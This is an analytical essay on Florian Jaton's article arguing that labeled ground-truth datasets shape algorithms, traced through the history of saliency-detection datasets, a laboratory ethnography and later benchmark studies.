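# Florian Jaton's "We get the algorithms of our ground truths" and the study of how labeled datasets define algorithms

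## Saliency detection and its first labeled datasets, 1998 to 2013

Florian Jaton's *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017) is an ethnographic article about a computer science laboratory whose members built a labeled collection of photographs to design an algorithm. It appeared in the journal *Social Studies of Science* while Jaton was a doctoral student in social sciences at the University of Lausanne. Computer scientists use the term ground truth for a database that pairs input data with the outputs people have decided are correct, such as photographs paired with outlines of the faces in them. They use these databases to design and evaluate algorithms. According to Jaton, the people who assemble the database therefore settle, "to a certain extent", what the algorithm computes and what counts as computing it well.

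The article belongs to the tradition of laboratory ethnography. In the 1980s Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, Karin Knorr-Cetina and Michael Lynch published studies that explained scientific facts through the everyday work of the scientists who produced them. Jaton wanted to describe algorithms in a similar way, while many social scientists had been treating them as powerful and inscrutable. He also borrowed the term problematization, which means the collective work of turning a vague concern into a defined, solvable problem. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) applied the term to three researchers who turned a worry about dwindling scallops in a French bay into the question of whether the larvae there anchor themselves. The researchers also presented their research program as something the fishermen, their scientific colleagues and the scallops all needed.

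Jaton studies the case of saliency detection, the automatic detection of the parts of an image that first attract a viewer's attention. Its possible uses include cropping photographs and fitting them to small screens. The three researchers he followed, whom he calls the Group, began work on their own database in November 2013. By then the field had a 15-year history. Jaton uses that history as evidence, and readers can check his account against the original papers.

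### From labeled images to a score

Jaton describes five steps behind a standard detection algorithm in image processing:

1. Researchers acquire a finite set of data, such as a few thousand photographs.
2. People mark the targets by hand. A target is the output that the ground truth lists as correct for a given input, such as the outline of a face.
3. Researchers gather the unmarked images and their marked counterparts in one database, the ground truth.
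4. They split the database at random and use one part, the training set, to work out the algorithm's calculations and parameters.
5. They run the algorithm on the other part, the evaluation set, and compare its outputs with the targets.

The last step produces the numbers researchers use to rank algorithms. In Jaton's example, an algorithm finds 30 targets, misses 18, and marks 12 things that are not targets. Its precision, the share of its detections that are targets, is 30/42, or 0.71. Its recall, the share of all targets that it detects, is 30/48, or 0.62. (The article's text describes recall as "the fraction of targets among the detected items", which is precision again, but the figure has the right values.) Both numbers depend on step two, because the same output would have earned a different score if the labelers had marked different targets.

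Labeling faces or cars is tedious but rarely controversial, because people agree on what a face is. Face detection therefore had many ground truths and many competing algorithms. Salient regions are harder to label because two people looking at the same street scene may notice different things first.

### Photographs without a reference, 1998

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) presented what Jaton calls the very first saliency-detection algorithm, modeled on early vision in primates. The program computes 42 maps of an image, six for contrasts in brightness, 12 for color and 24 for orientation. It strengthens the maps that have a few strong peaks, weakens those with many similar ones, and combines them into a single saliency map. A simulated neural network then selects the highest point on that map, suppresses it and moves on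 to the next. The program outputs a sequence of locations and doesn't outline any objects.

Itti and colleagues knew the right answer for their artificial images because they had placed the odd bar themselves. When one bar in an array differed from the rest in color or orientation, the program selected it first, however many other bars there were. When the odd bar differed only by a combination of features, search time grew linearly with the number of distractors. People behave the same way in both tasks. For photographs, the researchers wrote that "no objective reference is available for comparison", and that observers might disagree about which locations were the most salient.

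They still tested the model on photographs, where most of the locations it selected were objects such as faces, flags and vehicles. In 258 scenes containing a traffic sign, a red soda can or a warning triangle, they measured how rich in spatial frequencies each selected patch was. The first location scored 2.5 times the image average and the eighth 1.6 times, though the researchers cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model's path resembled that of human eyes. So Jaton slightly overstates the case when he writes in a note that the early algorithms could not be evaluated on natural images. The field did lack a way to score two algorithms on photographs against human judgments of saliency.

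### One object per picture, 2007

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Detect A Salient Object*, supplied such a reference by narrowing the question to which single object in a picture was the most salient. They treated every pixel as belonging either to that object or to the background. They modeled the task on face detection, except that nobody tells the algorithm in advance what kind of object to look for. Since people might still disagree about which object was the most salient, the researchers put it to a vote. The table shows their photographs at each stage of the selection.

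| Stage | Images left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, mostly from image forums and search engines | 130,099 | |
| First manual selection | more than 60,000 | Pictures without a salient or distinctive foreground object |
| Second manual selection | 20,840 | Pictures with a very large salient object, among others |
| Agreement among three labelers | about 13,000 | Pictures on which the labelers' rectangles differed too much |
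| Random draw | 5,000 | No particular kind of picture |

Liu and colleagues left out pictures with very large objects to keep the scores informative, not because of how people look at pictures. If an object fills 80% of a photograph, an algorithm that marks the whole photograph gets a precision of 0.80 and perfect recall without detecting anything. The researchers therefore chose the data partly to suit the measure.

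Three people then drew a rectangle around the most salient object in each of the 20,840 images, which took about three weeks. The researchers gave every pixel a value *g*, the share of labelers whose rectangle contained it: 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To measure agreement, they added up *g* over the pixels that all three labelers had included and divided by the sum of *g* over the whole image. An image counted as highly consistent if this ratio exceeded 0.8. Suppose all three rectangles share 90 pixels and one of them takes in 30 more. Those 30 pixels each have *g* = 1/3, so the ratio is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9 and the image passes. If two labelers choose a dog and the third chooses a child on the other side of the image, no pixel is in all three rectangles, so the ratio is zero and the image fails.

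Sixty-three percent of the images passed the threshold. The failed images shown in the paper include some with several separate foreground objects and one whose object has parts that are interesting in themselves. Itti and colleagues had worried about these same disagreements, which the threshold removed from the data without resolving.

According to Jaton's summary, the researchers manually removed pictures with several candidate objects before any labeling, but the original paper shows that some of these pictures reached the labelers and were removed only at the agreement test. This simplification is common. A later survey, *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* (2019), likewise describes each of the 20,840 images as having only one eye-catching object.

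Nine other people labeled the 5,000 images of the final draw, again with rectangles, and the average of their votes became the target for each image. For training, Liu and colleagues took 2,000 images from the full set of 20,840 and 1,000 from the set of 5,000. They tested on images from both sets, excluding those they had trained on. (Jaton mentions only a test on the 4,000 images left over from the smaller set.)

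Their algorithm combined three measurements: local contrast, how much a region's color differs from that of its surroundings, and how widely each color is spread over the picture. The researchers say they got the idea for the third from looking at sample images in their own database. They then fitted the weights to the labels, which gave 0.24, 0.54 and 0.22. This fitting is the most direct support for Jaton's thesis in this history, because other photographs or other rectangles would very likely have produced different weights.

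The comparison with older methods also depended on the new definition. The 1998 model produces points, so Liu and colleagues converted its output into a rectangle containing 95% of them, a task it was not designed for. They compared the results using the F-measure, a weighted combination of precision and recall. Their own algorithm made 34% less error than the 1998 model on the full set and 38% less on the 5,000 images with the clearest agreement, which fitted the new definition better. The 1998 model did have higher recall. Liu and colleagues replied that recall is of little use here, since marking the entire picture always achieves 100%, and the F-measure they chose gives precision more weight. Their argument is reasonable, but it also favored their own method.

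The researchers acknowledged that a single rectangle did not fully capture saliency, and listed other shapes, multiple objects and pictures with no salient object as future work. But they put the database online with the paper, so anyone who accepted its restricted definition could now publish a new saliency algorithm and report a score for it.

### Contours and competition, 2008 to 2013

The first revision replaced rectangles with contours. In *A two-stage approach to saliency detection in images*, Wang and Li (2008) labeled 300 images by hand to evaluate their own method. According to Jaton, they drew these at random from the 5,000 and traced the contour of each object, because a rectangle can penalize the more accurate result. If an object fills 60% of its rectangle, an algorithm that returns the exact outline has perfect precision against the rectangle but a recall of only 0.6, while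 one that returns the whole rectangle scores 1.0 on both. Against the true contour, the outline scores 1.0 on both and the rectangle's precision drops to 0.6, so a change in the targets alone can decide which algorithm is better.

In 2009 Achanta, Hemami and colleagues, in *Frequency-tuned Salient Region Detection*, called rectangles "far from accurate", citing Wang and Li, and traced contours in 1,000 images from the 2007 database. On these their method beat five others in both precision and recall. The method itself is very simple. It blurs the image slightly and gives each pixel a saliency equal to the distance between its color and the average color of the whole picture:

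*S*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*I*<sub>mean</sub> − *I*<sub>blurred</sub>(*x*, *y*)‖

Achanta and colleagues chose the blur by reasoning about which spatial frequencies a saliency map should keep, and fitted nothing to labeled images. Their method therefore skips step four of the workflow and uses the ground truth only for evaluation. Jaton's claim that both low-level and high-level detection algorithms were bound to all five steps is too general. The labeled images determined how a method like this one ranked, but influenced its design at most indirectly. They may well have raised its rank, since a formula that picks out unusual colors should do well on photographs of one object against a plain background.

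Such photographs dominated the shared datasets. *What is a salient object?* (2014), written from inside the field, describes the scenes in the 5,000-image set and its companions as close-ups of single objects on uniform backgrounds. In agreement with Jaton's history, it also dates a second wave of saliency research to the work of Liu, Achanta and their colleagues, who turned the task into separating foreground from background. Other collections included SED, which had 100 single-object and 100 two-object images. Jaton reproduces a table from a 2013 paper that compares a growing list of algorithms on SED, Achanta's 1,000 images and a third set, with a second table for running times. The 2007 photographs also stayed in use. *Salient Object Detection* (2014) trained its method on 3,000 of the 5,000. By then researchers had replaced the rectangles with contours, but they traced the object inside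 each original rectangle, so the choice of object still dated from 2007.

Jaton concludes that the framing of saliency as one object against a background "remained unchallenged" up to 2013, which is true of the work that followed from Liu and colleagues. But other researchers were scoring saliency models against recordings of where people's eyes rest on an image, which don't mark out objects. Jaton cites one such benchmark, by Judd and colleagues, but counts it among the datasets that only widened the scope of the 2007 definition.

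Riche, Duvinage and colleagues (2013), in *A study of parameters affecting visual saliency assessment*, scored 12 models on images that had both eye recordings and hand-labeled regions. The rankings under these two references differed significantly, but Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.82 by one metric and 0.88 by another, which the researchers considered strong. That reading is a little generous, because two unrelated rankings average 0.5 on this scale, and 0.82 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of 0.64. Still, a model that did well on one reference was unlikely to fail completely on the other. Riche and colleagues found that the size of the salient region could matter more than the choice of reference. Achanta's method worked well only on large regions, and the first requirement that Achanta and colleagues had set for a saliency detector was that it should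 emphasize the largest salient objects.

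## The laboratory project Jaton followed, 2013 to 2015

From November 2013 to December 2015, Jaton was a participant observer in a computational photography laboratory, which he calls the Lab, at a European technical institute. Two doctoral students and a post-doc there (the Group) were starting a paper on saliency detection. He followed their project from its first meeting until a conference rejected the paper in June 2014. One student had worked on segmentation, which means separating the objects in a picture along their exact outlines, and the other on face detection.

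Jaton relies mainly on recordings of the Group's weekly meetings in the Lab's cafeteria. In an interview with Ilana Gershon about his later book, he said he also used notebooks and cameras, and took a crash course in linear algebra and analysis so he could talk adequately about the work. Jaton also took part in the project. At one meeting he reported on the balance of the image collection, after the face-detection student had shown him what to improve.

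The recordings are good evidence of why the Group made its choices, because its members gave their reasons before they knew how the project would end. But Jaton keeps the researchers anonymous, so readers can't check his account of the database and the algorithm the way they can check his history of the field.

### Several objects, with faces, in order of importance

At the first meeting, on November 7, 2013, the post-doc explained that most saliency models detected objects but did not account for faces, although faces usually attract the eye at once. The segmentation student added that the models worked only on simple pictures with one or two objects. The Group wanted an algorithm that would find several objects and faces in a cluttered photograph, outline them, and grade their importance, so that one face could rank above another, and that second face above an object.

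This plan suited what the members could already do. The segmentation student had a model that used contrast to separate objects from their surroundings, and the other student had a face detector. Face detectors return only rectangles, but the Group hoped to outline the faces by combining the detector with the model. This would go further than earlier research, which had already combined face detection with saliency.

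Grading required many labelers, because one person can only mark an object or leave it unmarked, whereas the share of 30 people who mark it can serve as its grade. In 2007, labelers already agreed on the object, so averaging their rectangles mostly showed where they had put its edges. By 2013 companies offered crowdsourcing, which passes small paid tasks to workers online, and the Group could afford it. Jaton argues that the new definition would have been much harder to put into practice without crowdsourcing.

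### Building the database

The post-doc wanted at least 1,000 images. By December 2013 the Group had 800, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and 632 of them contained human faces. The images were more cluttered than those in the older datasets, which the members complained were unrealistic, but they weren't a random sample of people's photographs. The Group included so many faces because it considered them its main contribution.

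On November 21 the members discussed a basketball photograph. The face-detection student liked the contrast between ball and faces but recognized some of the players, and worried that workers would mark a face because they knew it. The post-doc agreed that fame probably makes a face more important, and wanted to avoid modeling that effect. So the Group counted the attention a face attracts as part of saliency, but treated the extra attention a familiar face attracts as a distortion. The choice is defensible, but it helped define saliency, and the members made it while sorting photographs. They also wanted faces of different sizes and angles. Equalizing the numbers was too laborious, so the post-doc settled for covering the range.

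In December the post-doc asked whether the workers could trace outlines directly. The segmentation student expected the results to be sloppy, or too slow and expensive. The student thought people disagree about which things are salient but hardly at all about where a thing ends: "You know where the tree ends". The Group therefore asked the workers for rectangles and traced the outlines itself.

The web application for drawing the rectangles took seven scripts and about 1,000 lines of code, in languages that image-processing researchers don't necessarily know well. In January 2014 the Group opened it to 30 paid workers, at a cost of about $950, or $1.19 per image. By February the Group had tens of thousands of rectangles, an average of at least 25 per image.

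Turning these into targets took almost another month. For each picture the Group laid all the rectangles on top of each other, which gave a weight map: the more rectangles covered a spot, the higher its weight. It then used Otsu's threshold, a standard method from 1979, to separate the heavy regions from the light ones. The method tries every possible cutoff and keeps the one that maximizes

*p*<sub>low</sub> × *p*<sub>high</sub> × (*m*<sub>high</sub> − *m*<sub>low</sub>)²

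where *p* is the share of pixels on each side of the cutoff and *m* is their average weight. A good cutoff therefore leaves two sizable groups whose averages lie far apart. Next the members spent a week tracing the objects and faces inside the surviving regions by hand. Finally they gave each traced feature the mean weight of its region.

Here is an invented picture, with 100 cells in place of pixels, to show the arithmetic. Ten workers have labeled it. Nine marked a child's face, two of them with tighter rectangles than the rest. Six marked a dog, and one marked a bicycle.

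| Part of the invented picture | Cells | Rectangles over each cell | After the threshold | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's face | 10 | 9 on six cells, 7 on four | Kept | 0.82 |
| Dog | 10 | 6 | Kept | 0.60 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 1 | Dropped | 0 |
| Background | 70 | 0 | Dropped | 0 |

A cutoff between 0 and 1 rectangles scores 5.4 on the formula, one between 1 and 6 scores 7.8, and the two higher cutoffs score 5.0 and 3.6. The second cutoff scores highest, and it excludes the bicycle. The face's region has a mean weight of (6 × 9 + 4 × 7)/10 = 8.2 out of ten workers, so every cell inside the traced outline of the face gets 0.82.

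The cutoff depends on what else is in the picture. If the bicycle had been alone, the only possible cutoff would have kept it on its single vote, with a value of 0.10. So the Group's targets were graded, but only for features that had first passed a yes-or-no test, and the same vote could be enough to pass in one picture but not in another.

### The algorithm and its rejection

The Group drew 250 images at random as its training set and spent almost a month looking for numerical features that linked the photographs to their targets. The features it used included how compact a region is and how much an element differs from the others. It then ran its algorithm and several previously published algorithms on the remaining 550 or so images. The new algorithm clearly outperformed all the others on precision and recall.

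These two measures need targets that are either salient or not. Jaton doesn't explain how the Group converted its graded values to that form, so the result is weak evidence that the algorithm could grade importance, one of the main aims.

The Group submitted the paper to an important European conference on image processing, and on June 19, 2014 the reviewers rejected it. They found the technical side sound but doubted that face information was useful for saliency detection. All three also objected that the Group had tested its algorithm only on its own database. One asked for results on the public benchmarks, since the paper presented the algorithm as better than the state of the art. Another also wanted separate results for pictures with and without faces, to see what the faces contributed. The objection about the database was reasonable, because people who choose both the test and the algorithm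 can favor the algorithm without meaning to, and using a test built by someone else is a check on that.

The face-detection student gave Jaton the Group's answer the same day. The model was for faces and multiple features, and most of the other datasets had no more than ten face images. Those datasets showed a car or a bird in the center, so testing on them "just makes no sense". The student added that researchers who make a classical improvement can count on presenting it at the important conferences, while people misunderstand new things. The argument about the datasets also has force, because the reviewers could not have judged from a low score on pictures of single birds whether the algorithm could find four faces in a crowd.

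Another reason, according to Jaton, is that the older algorithms would have outperformed the Group's on the older datasets. He is probably right, but he reports no scores, and he says the test would have been technically easy. The Group could have published the low scores with an explanation, which would have shown readers how much accuracy the algorithm lost on ordinary objects. The student's argument also makes the Group's win less convincing, because nobody had designed the competing algorithms for crowded pictures of faces.

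The Group could have met some of the reviewers' requests. Its database had 168 pictures without faces, and a random split would have left about 115 of them for testing, enough for a separate score. According to the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *datasets* list, the public collection FiFA (2007) has 200 scenes with many types of faces and the eye movements of eight viewers. Its makers used it to test saliency models that included face detectors and to establish that faces strongly attract observers, which answers the reviewers' doubt about faces. But FiFA also belonged to the neighboring line of research on eye movements, so the Group would have needed a different way of scoring its outlines.

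A year later the Group submitted a second paper to a smaller conference. The database and the algorithm were the same, but the paper now presented the database as the contribution and the algorithm as one example of what people could do with it. The paper won the prize for best short paper. The new presentation very likely helped, since the first paper's reviewers had objected mainly to its claim of better performance. But it doesn't fully explain the prize, because the conference and presumably the reviewers had also changed.

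### Later datasets with several objects

Graded judgments of several objects were not entirely new in 2013. Yildirim, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Salient Object Detection in Natural Images with Multiple Objects*, reviewed how researchers had built seven earlier datasets. For SOD, from 2010, seven people had ranked the salient objects in each picture. For PASCAL-S, 12 people had clicked on objects, and each object's value was the number of clicks divided by the number of people. In both cases, researchers then scored algorithms against yes-or-no maps. This qualifies Jaton's point about crowdsourcing, because seven people in a laboratory were enough to rank objects, but researchers were not in the habit of scoring algorithms on the ranking.

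Yildirim and colleagues built a dataset called SalMoN for that purpose. It has 588 photographs with 2,434 outlined objects, about four per picture, and three separate grades for every object. The first grade came from 95 people who looked freely at pictures for five seconds each while a device tracked their eyes. For the other two, online workers clicked on the important objects they noticed at first glance, or drew rectangles around them. If 27 of 35 people drew a rectangle that sufficiently overlapped an object, its rectangle grade was 27/35, or 0.77.

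The three grades agreed only in part. When the researchers fitted a curve to each pair, the clicks accounted for 79% of the variation in the rectangle grades, and the eye movements for only 48%. So even a graded ground truth depends on what its makers ask people to do. It can also reflect habits unrelated to importance. Most people clicked from left to right, which made objects on the left seem slightly more salient.

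The researchers then ran 17 published algorithms on the photographs. Some did well when every object counted as equally salient but less well when the grades counted, and others did the reverse. Both tests used the same pictures, so the change in the algorithms' ranking came from the targets alone. This is clearer evidence for Jaton's thesis than the Group's comparison, in which both the pictures and the targets differed from those in the older datasets. However, many of the differences between algorithms were small, and the researchers call them significant because of the number of objects, without reporting a statistical test.

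The choice of measure also affects which algorithm counts as better. Suppose two objects have true grades of 0.48 and 0.52, and an algorithm returns 0.51 and 0.49. Its average error is only 0.03, but it puts the objects in the wrong order. Another algorithm that returns 0.0 and 0.5 for objects graded 0.3 and 0.8 has an average error of 0.3 but orders them correctly. The first algorithm would be adequate for deciding how strongly to compress each part of an image, and the second for deciding which object to name first in a caption.

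By 2026 the main benchmarks were no longer restricted to one object per picture. *MIMONet* (2026) tests a new detection model on six widely used datasets, and in one of them, HKU-IS, most of the 4,447 images have several salient objects. *U2Mamba* (2026) compares its model with ten others on five of the same six. The yes-or-no part of the 2007 definition has lasted much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Salient Object Detection from an Observer-Centric Perspective* that these datasets typically give a single correct mask for each image, as if all observers agreed.

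The usual scores also favor the biggest object. Bao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection*, showed mathematically that common measures weight each part of an image by its size. For example, in a picture with one large salient object and a small one that fills 1% of the frame, an algorithm that outlines the large object perfectly but misses the small one has an average error per pixel of 0.01. An algorithm that finds both but gets the large one's edges wrong over 2% of the frame has an error of 0.02 and ranks lower. Benchmarks with several objects can therefore still reward algorithms that find only one. Bao and colleagues propose scoring each object separately and then averaging the scores.

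Graded saliency is now a separate task, called salient object ranking, and people have begun to apply it. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) describes an assistant for people with low vision that uses a ranking model trained on human eye movements. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) uses methods from the same literature to score how much each button on a website's consent notice stands out, and finds that "accept" tends to score higher than "reject" and "manage".

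Some researchers now want saliency to depend on the person looking. *Determined by User Needs* (2026) proposes detecting the objects that match what a user is searching for. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 33,000 images with 152,000 instruction-mask pairs. In their example, a picture contains bread and a laptop, and the right answer is the bread for someone preparing breakfast and the laptop for someone checking email. A language model made up these viewers. It received the picture with one object outlined and wrote a description of a person who would look at that object, and five human annotators reviewed the descriptions that passed an automatic check. The dataset also covers viewers with no specific purpose, which was the original problem of saliency detection. For these viewers, the researchers kept only pictures in which a language model found a single, unambiguous salient object.

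## The argument of 2017, its limits and Jaton's later extensions

Jaton draws a general argument from the Group's project, in five steps:

1. No existing ground truth listed the right outputs for the Group's task, so the Group had to build one first.
2. It took the algorithm's numerical features from one part of this database and its scores from the rest. Without the database there would have been no algorithm.
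3. Designers in other fields depend on similar references. Jaton names climate models, spam filters, handwriting recognition and automated trading.
4. People who run such an algorithm on new data therefore reproduce, to some extent, the choices of whoever built its ground truth.
5. Anyone who wants different algorithms can start with the ground truths, and Jaton suggests that psychologists, linguists, artists, activists and other citizens could help to build them.

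Jaton's argument leads him to distinguish two ways of looking at an algorithm. The axiomatic perspective takes the problem as given and treats the algorithm as the best way to solve it. The problem-oriented perspective treats the algorithm as a way to retrieve outputs that people defined beforehand. If a saliency detector ignores a bicycle, someone taking the axiomatic perspective would look for a fault in the calculations, while someone taking the problem-oriented perspective would check whether the labelers had marked any bicycles. Jaton considers both perspectives legitimate and grants that computer scientists need the axiomatic one, because nobody can work out a method without accepting for the time being what it should produce.

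Jaton bases the first two steps on what he saw and the third on other scholars' work. His trading example stretches the term "ground truth" because it includes the literature of financial economics, and a body of theory doesn't pair inputs with outputs. Some algorithms need no labeled reference. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can be proved correct without one. Jaton is more careful in *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021), the book that grew out of his fieldwork. He calls it unwise to state a property common to all algorithms, and suggests as a reasonable hypothesis that ground truths lie behind many of them.

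The case doesn't provide the evidence that the fifth step needs. The Group involved 30 outsiders, but they only drew rectangles and had no say in what the problem was. Jaton cites three works in support of cooperative design, including Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). Torralba and Efros's technical advice is to use several search engines, let a crowd label the images, and borrow examples of what is not a car from other datasets. They don't propose that people outside computer vision help decide what a dataset is for.

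### What "to a certain extent" concedes

Jaton doesn't claim that a ground truth determines an algorithm. The Group still had to make mathematical choices and turn them into code, and he writes that its algorithm "could not be reduced to its ground truth". In the book, ground-truthing is one of three entangled activities, along with programming and formulating (expressing the relation between inputs and targets mathematically).

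The importance of these other activities is easiest to see where many people have used the same ground truth. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and for years it was the main benchmark for image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared models from about a decade of work on it. AlexNet, an early neural network, classified 56.5% of the photographs correctly, and the best model of 2018 classified 82.9% correctly. The labels limited all the models to the same classes, but how often a model chose the right class depended on the mathematical choices made in designing it.

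### Comparing algorithms from different ground truths

Jaton's boldest claim is that algorithms derived from ground truths with different targets are "irreducibly different and not commensurable". Two algorithms are commensurable if people can meaningfully compare their scores on one scale. According to Jaton, one algorithm can count as more efficient than another only if both come from the same or very similar ground truths.

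An invented image shows why this is plausible. It contains one bird in the center and two faces at the side. Dataset A lists only the bird as a target, and dataset B lists all three. The score is F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An algorithm that finds only the bird is perfect on A. On B its precision is still 1, but its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is (2 × 1/3)/(4/3) = 0.5.

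| What the algorithm marks | F1 on dataset A | F1 on dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| The bird | 1 | 0.5 |
| The bird and both faces | 0.5 | 1 |
| The bird and a patch of empty sky | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The first two algorithms swap ranks when the dataset changes, and both average 0.75, so someone has to say which targets matter before choosing between them. But if the third algorithm came from dataset B, the bird-only algorithm, which came from A, would still beat it on both datasets. So algorithms from different datasets can sometimes be ranked. Even the first two can be ranked once a user has a purpose, such as cropping pictures for a birdwatching site.

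Real benchmarks contain similar cases. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that the usual ImageNet scoring often counts a model's answer as wrong when it names an object in the photograph other than the labeled one.

Jaton's claim also undermines the Group's own result. If algorithms built from ground truths with different targets cannot be meaningfully compared, then outperforming rivals on the new database does not show that the Group's algorithm is better. Jaton partly accepts this when he suggests that the Group confused better performance with a better ground truth. But he also credits Liu and colleagues with making performance evaluations possible in 2007, even though they too compared their algorithm with older ones that were not designed to find a single object.

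The Group never ran the tests on older datasets that its reviewers had asked for, so Jaton's case contains no evidence about what would have happened. In the book he nevertheless strengthens his prediction, writing that the older algorithms would "certainly" have won on those datasets. Elsewhere he softens his wording. He writes that image-processing algorithms "can be" bound to their ground truths, whereas in 2017 he wrote that they are. He also drops the word "only" from his rule about which comparisons are allowed, but keeps the sentence about commensurability.

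### What happens when researchers change the dataset

Torralba and Efros had already run tests of this kind in 2011. They took six image datasets that all contained labeled cars and people, trained the same kind of program on each, and tested every version on all six. When the task was to pick out photographs that contained a car, the programs' mean score (average precision, out of 100) was 53.4 on the dataset they had trained on and 27.5 on the others. A program trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2 to 32.6.

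Two ground truths can share a label without being equivalent. These datasets nominally had the same target, but Caltech's cars mostly appeared from the side, and many of ImageNet's were racing cars. Torralba and Efros trained another program to tell which of five datasets a cropped picture of a car came from, and it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Their results also bear on Jaton's "certainly". Across the two kinds of object and the two tasks, a program trained on the test's own dataset outperformed programs trained on other datasets in 20 of 24 comparisons. In three of the four exceptions the margin was under one point, so those three may be noise. The advantage of training on the test's own dataset is therefore measurable and strong, but not certain.

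Recht and colleagues tested whether rankings survive a change of test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet by copying the original procedure, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the same labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The first model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, while those in 21st, 30th and 64th place stayed exactly where they were. A simple formula predicts the new accuracy from the old:

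new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For a model with 78.3% on the old photographs, this gives 66.7%, and the real model with that score got 67.0%. Because the slope is greater than 1, the better models lost slightly less, whereas one would expect them to lose more if they had merely adapted to the old test. Recht and colleagues could also restore the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidate photographs. The way people had cleaned the data therefore strongly affected the absolute scores but not the ranking.

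This doesn't refute Jaton, since he would call a copy made by the same procedure a very similar ground truth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a harder test, in which Salaudeen and Hardt changed both the training data and the test data. They took six learning algorithms that had each brought progress on ImageNet and trained them from scratch on a separate image dataset called ImageNot, where the gains were similar.

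Only the learning method carried over, because the trained programs were new. The word "algorithm" can mean either the method or the trained program, and Jaton's thesis fits trained programs much better. The two were hard to separate in the Group's case because its members had found their features by studying their own training images. Researchers who use neural networks can apply one learning method to many ground truths and compare it with other methods on each.

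Even so, rankings don't carry over everywhere, and may hold only within a family of datasets. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined image collections that were not scraped from the web. Models that did well on some of these collections tended to do well on the others, a pattern that ImageNet accuracy didn't fully capture. The researchers suspect that making models larger helps mainly on web photographs, while other techniques, such as training on altered copies of the images, help on the rest.

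In saliency detection itself, *Salient Objects in Clutter* (2021) comes close to the test that the Group avoided. The researchers trained one detector on 800 images from a single dataset, tested it on 200 images from each of the others, and repeated this for every dataset. On SOC, their own collection of cluttered scenes, versions trained on other datasets averaged 0.813 out of 1, and on another difficult set they averaged 0.773. Both averages were lower than those on the remaining datasets, but not drastically. For models that predict eye movements, *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) recommends testing on several datasets without retraining. It also proposes giving a model separate settings for the quirks of each dataset, so that it doesn't have to infer which dataset an image came from. This approach estimates part of the difference between ground truths, which would be impossible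 if the models were irreducibly different.

### Algorithms that learn without labels

An obvious objection to Jaton's argument is that many algorithms learn without labels. In supervised learning, a program adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. In unsupervised learning, it receives only the inputs and looks for regularities in them, so nobody has to build a ground truth for its training.

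In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, Jaton (2021) replies that researchers still use labeled data to show that unsupervised algorithms work. He looked at four papers on unsupervised methods that were finalists for the best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2019. One was about estimating the pose of a hand, and another was about estimating the motion between video frames. All four reported scores on labeled benchmarks, most of which other groups had built. Jaton calls this a practical imperative, since the researchers could hardly have published without such scores.

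Four papers from one conference are a small sample, and Jaton admits that he chose them rather arbitrarily. But researchers still judge algorithms against labeled datasets. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) examines models that learn from unlabeled images and notes that researchers routinely rank them by their ImageNet scores. About 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, so even a model initially trained without labels may be ranked partly by how well it tells them apart.

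The reply defends only half of the 2017 argument. The Group used its ground truth both to derive the algorithm's features and to score it, whereas here researchers use labels only for scoring. The labels can still influence design indirectly, because researchers keep the versions that score well.

Jaton also describes a case with no labeled benchmark. Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey Bowker had applied an unsupervised program to data from Facebook users, and they had to choose the number of topics, clean the data and decide what the resulting clusters meant. To cover such work, Jaton extends his term from ground truths to ground-truthing, meaning any activity that serves to establish that an algorithm is correct. The broader term makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative, because if every check counts as ground-truthing, it is not surprising that every useful algorithm needs some.

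Jaton leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. The omission matters because the program's designers can specify how to score a result without listing any correct results.

### Bias, hesitation and techno-moral graphs

In the same article, Jaton gives a positive account of bias. He draws on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learning program without bias would be nearly useless. Suppose a program has learned that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. For 3, a doubling rule gives 6, while a rule based on powers of two gives 8. Both rules fit the examples, so choosing between them requires some other basis, which Mitchell called a bias. Jaton concludes that learning always needs a reference outside itself, that ground truths usually provide it, and that a machine-learning algorithm free of bias is a contradiction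 in terms. He says people must still fight discrimination, and he wants designers to examine which biases they build in, because they can't remove them all.

Mitchell's argument doesn't support Jaton's point about ground truths. His definition of bias, which Jaton quotes in a note, covers only reasons other than consistency with the training examples, and the labels are part of those examples. In the number puzzle, the labels are the answers 2 and 4, and the bias is the preference for doubling, which is part of the program's mathematical design. If anything, Mitchell's argument shows why Jaton needs the words "to a certain extent", since one ground truth can produce algorithms that disagree about every new case. Jaton's advice to examine datasets is still sensible because somebody has to choose the examples, but it doesn't follow from Mitchell.

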